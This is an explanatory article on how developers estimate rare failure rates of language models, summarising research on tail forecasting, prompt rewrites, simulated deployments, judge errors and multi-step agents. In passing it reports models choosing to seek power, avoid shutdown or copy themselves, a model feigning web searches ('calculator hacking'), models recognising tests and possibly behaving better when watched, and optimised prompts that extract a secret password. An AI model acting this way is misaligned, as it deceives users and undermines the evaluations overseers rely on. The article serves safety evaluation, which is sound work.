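Suppose each test fails independently with probability p. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

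(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If p were above this limit, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be less than 5%. The table applies the limit to a service that receives a billion requests a day, assuming that those requests resemble the tests. Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Daily failures not excluded |
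|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below this limit. A model that failed once in 1,000 requests would pass all 10,000 tests only about 0.005% of the time. It would pass them all 90% of the time if it failed once in 100,000 requests, and 99.999% of the time if it failed once in a billion. The clean result therefore practically rules out a rate of one in 1,000 but hardly helps to choose between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For this service, those last two rates would mean 10,000 failures a day and one failure a day, respectively.

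### Many answers to a few prompts

The n in 3/n counts independent tests, and several answers to the same prompt may not be independent. Suppose 1% of prompts always make a model fail and the rest never do. A test with one answer to each of 10,000 random prompts would almost certainly find a failure. A test with 100 answers to each of 100 random prompts also has 10,000 answers, but it has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding no failures, and adding more answers to the same prompts wouldn't lower that chance.

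If every prompt instead has the same small chance of failure, the two tests are equally good. Real failures are in between, since the probability varies between prompts but is seldom exactly 0 or 1. Counting prompts is the safe choice and gives a limit of 3% for the second test. Even different prompts can be too similar to count separately, for instance if one template produced them all.

### Forecasting from near misses

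If a test records only passes and failures, a prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful answer gets the same result as one with a one-in-a-trillion chance whenever both pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the query makes the model show the target behaviour. They then extrapolate from the highest probabilities in a small test to the highest in a large deployment.

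They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. A probability of 10⁻¹⁰ has a score of −3.14, and 10⁻⁷ has a score of −2.78.

The extrapolation comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families of distributions. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of exceeding x is

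S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ and β set its location and width. For large x this is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β), so its logarithm falls along a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores behave in the same way:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so the forecast for it is

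ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻¹⁰, and the highest is 10⁻⁷. The magnitude of the exponent falls from 10 to 7, so the factor is 0.7. The next table continues this pattern, and its last column shows the results if the highest value had been 10⁻⁸ instead.

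| One query in … reaches | If the top test value is 10⁻⁷ | If the top test value is 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1,000 (measured) | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 billion | 15% | 0.8% |

No query in the test came close to producing the behaviour, yet the forecast is that a billion queries would include one that produces it 15% of the time. The forecast is also sensitive to chance, since changing the top value by a factor of 10 changes the forecast for 100,000 queries by a factor of about 50. A fit to ten scores varies less than this two-point fit, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the particular test set still affects their forecasts.

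From the forecast scores they calculate three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

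The aggregate risk can be high even if every single query is fairly safe, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiments concerned dangerous information about 10 chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit the information. Jones and colleagues removed queries that contained the key word of the answer, then used small subsets of the rest as tests and much larger subsets as simulated deployments. The targets were two Claude models and their corresponding base models.

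Measuring an elicitation probability by sampling takes a lot of compute, so most of the experiments used a substitute that needs less, the probability that the model gives one fixed harmful sentence. The experiments also measured the probability of just the key word, given the query and the earlier words of the sentence, which corresponds to an attacker who can write the beginning of the answer.

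In a second set of experiments, on misaligned actions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The queries were roughly 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions developers give a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine.

The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of 10. The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

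| Behaviour | Forecast | Line through top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed harmful sentence | Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fixed harmful sentence | Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Harmful key word | Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misaligned choice | Worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choice | Behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

For the fixed sentences, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests gave better forecasts. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, highlights the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, of which 86% were within a factor of 10. The line underestimated the true value in 34% of cases and the normal distribution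 did so in 72%, making the model look safer than it was.

The errors for misaligned choices are small partly because, for some questions, a system prompt in the test had already made the misaligned answer more likely than not. On the questions where no system prompt had done this, the line's error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the normal distribution.

A fixed sentence covers only one wording of the harmful information, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The worst-query forecast was off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest value from the test. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the deployment, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. These errors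 look much smaller than those for fixed sentences, but the probabilities also varied less, because a few hundred samples per query can't measure very small ones.

The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas a billion queries is a million times more than 1,000. Jones and colleagues think their method could extend to such scales, since the line only has to go somewhat further on logarithmic axes, but nobody has checked whether the scores stay on the line. They also suggest updating the forecast with data collected during deployment, which would shorten the extrapolation.

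### Rare kinds of prompt

Forecasting went less well in a later test on real users' prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They defined the elicitation probability as the chance that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

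The paper attributes errors in such forecasts to several sources, including noise and curvature. Noise arises because the highest test scores depend on which queries happened to be in the test. At the usual settings, it makes forecasts too high on average, which fits the results for fixed sentences. Curvature makes the forecast too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, and too high if they level off.

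For safety, the most serious source of forecast error is a kind of prompt that is missing from the test. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts ended in text that a search program had optimised to extract it. A test of 44 prompts contains 0.14 of these on average, so it usually has none, while a deployment of 891 prompts contains about three. When the test has none, the forecast line describes only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a better forecasting formula cannot help if scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones.

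This may explain why the original results were better. A single model wrote all the queries about a given substance from the same instructions, so they were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model instead of changing the formula. They use the forecast error as the training loss, so that the model's highest scores follow the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Training requires a large set of prompts that includes the rare kinds, so it can't prepare a model for a kind that nobody has thought of.

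### The same request in other words

Rare kinds of prompt can look ordinary. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. They then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each version. The first two columns of figures in the table are for a single request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The last two come from a check that used plain sampling, with 100 answers to each of 100 requests.

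| Model | One request, original wording | Same request, worst rewrite | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% | 5% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 45% | 17% | 64% |

For Llama, one rewrite made a harmful answer about two million times more likely. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but the plain sampling confirms that the worst rewrites are more dangerous.

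Some of the rewrites also change the request slightly. In one original, a customer wants to trick a shop into a refund, while the rewrite only asks for help with a refund claim and mentions that the customer is at fault. A model might reasonably be more willing to answer the rewrite. Angell and colleagues consider the rewrites generally equivalent in meaning, and real users' requests also differ in small ways like this. A test that includes only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the risk.

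They next asked whether estimates for some queries predict the worst case among others. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of the test queries have an elicitation probability above 10%, there is a 63% chance that 100 new queries will include at least one such query. Angell and colleagues estimated F from a test set containing 30% of the 7,725 rewrites, and found that the formula predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well.

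This was easier than predicting a real deployment because the data were split by rewrite, not by request. The chance that none of a request's 25 rewrites landed in the test set is 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500, so nearly every request in the simulated deployment had also appeared in the test with different wording. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the test set. The formula takes F directly from the test data, so it gives a chance of zero for any τ above the highest value seen there. Estimating the chance for higher values of τ requires a fitted tail like that of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates in that method in place of the fixed sentences.

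### Testing on real conversations

Reusing what people have already asked can make a test resemble deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each conversation after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they repeated the check on real traffic to see whether the predicted rates were right.

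The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, report results on "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the Challenging Prompts.

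Assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was a stronger baseline. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better on average. But it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the ones a developer most needs to know about.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues found that the main problem was a difference between the software that ran the model in the simulation and the software users had, not the prompts. Without this difference, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

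Old conversations also leave some uses out. The data excluded business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files. If a new model can do something the old one couldn't, people will send it requests that no earlier conversation contains.

### Tests that the model recognises

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each was a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of standard evaluations as tests, along with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

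A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in alignment evaluations, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. A model that does notice a test may not change its behaviour.

In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, only about 100 of 10,000 clean tests carry any information about its behaviour in use, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 3%. If it recognises every test, the tests set no upper limit. Reusing real conversations helps here too, since all three measures of test awareness in the simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic.

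### Users who look for failures

The 3/n limit and the tail forecasts both treat users' requests as random draws, but people who want a harmful answer change the wording after each refusal and share the wordings that work.

If one request in a million makes a model fail, a service that gets a billion requests a day has 1,000 failures a day. If someone publishes a prompt that causes the failure, and failing requests rise to one in a thousand, there are a million failures a day, although the model hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues leave out users who reuse prompts that worked. Their simulated attackers write many queries but don't learn from the answers.

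Developers can search for failures before release, but it is hard to estimate a failure rate from the results. As Jones and colleagues note, an optimised search can find a failure too rare to come up in practice. It can also miss one that users will find in a different way.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge's false alarms can far outnumber the real failures. In the earlier example, the judge raised about a thousand false flags and one correct flag in a million answers.

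In principle, a correction is possible. If the judge flags a share s of harmful answers and a share f of harmless ones, the true rate P satisfies

flagged share = sP + f(1 − P), so P = (flagged share − f)/(s − f)

If the judge flags 80% of harmful answers (s) and 0.1% of harmless ones (f), and one answer in a million is harmful (P = 10⁻⁶), it flags 0.10008% of all answers, compared with 0.1% if none were harmful. The developer would need about 1.6 billion answers to reduce the random error in the flagged share to the size of this difference, and would also have to know f to better than one part in a thousand.

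It is usually more practical for people to read the thousand flagged answers, since reading all million would be unmanageable. A second judge can also help. If it has the same false alarm rate but errs on unrelated answers, both judges will wrongly flag only about one harmless answer in a million, and nearly half of the answers they both flag will be real failures. However, two language models may well misread the same answers.

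A clean result is also weaker evidence if the judge misses harmful answers. If it misses half of them at random, the upper limit on the true failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it can't recognise a certain kind of harm at all, the test puts no limit on the rate of that harm, however large n is.

Williams and colleagues compared predicted and real rates, using the same model to judge answers before and after release. Agreement between the two rates shows that they can predict how often the judge will flag an answer, but a mistake the judge makes both times would go unnoticed. Some judgements also depend on reading the tested model's reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly.

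### Agents that take hundreds of steps

An agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or sending network requests, and any of them can go wrong. These small risks add up over a task just as they do over many requests to a model. Williams and colleagues say that a typical task can involve hundreds of actions. The table is based on 300 actions per task and a million tasks a day.

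| Failure rate per step | Chance of a failure per task | Tasks with a failure per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,333 | 8.6% | 86,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.003% | 30 |

The first row is the upper limit from 10,000 single-step tests without a failure. Testing whole tasks avoids this build-up, because 10,000 tasks without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate per task at 0.03%. However, each test takes far more computation. Whole tasks also cover failures that depend on earlier steps. For example, an agent might delete the wrong files only after an unexpected error message on step 200, and a test of isolated steps could detect this only if its designers had included that situation.

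The tests also need a realistic environment. If the agent acted on live systems, the test could cause the damage it is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore use another language model to simulate the results of the agent's actions, and they tried this on about 120,000 programming tasks from OpenAI employees. To check realism, they showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past results and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

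### What developers report

To apply the 3/n limit to a published result, a reader needs to know how many different prompts the developer used, where the prompts came from, how many answers the model gave to each and how often the judge is wrong. Angell and colleagues find that many safety evaluations use only one or a few answers per prompt, while some use hundreds. Williams and colleagues describe tests made of deliberately difficult prompts as common across the industry, but these tests don't directly measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

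Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish predicted rates in system cards before release and measured rates afterwards. For GPT-5.4, they predicted no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or higher, and their check of real conversations found none. A random sample of about 100,000 conversations with no failures would put the 95% upper confidence limit at the same rate. At a billion conversations a day, a behaviour just below that rate would still occur nearly 30,000 times a day.

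Simulations mostly miss rarer failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including. They suggest oversampling the conversations that are likely to go wrong, as in importance sampling. This can work only if the old conversations include some that would trigger the failure in the new model.
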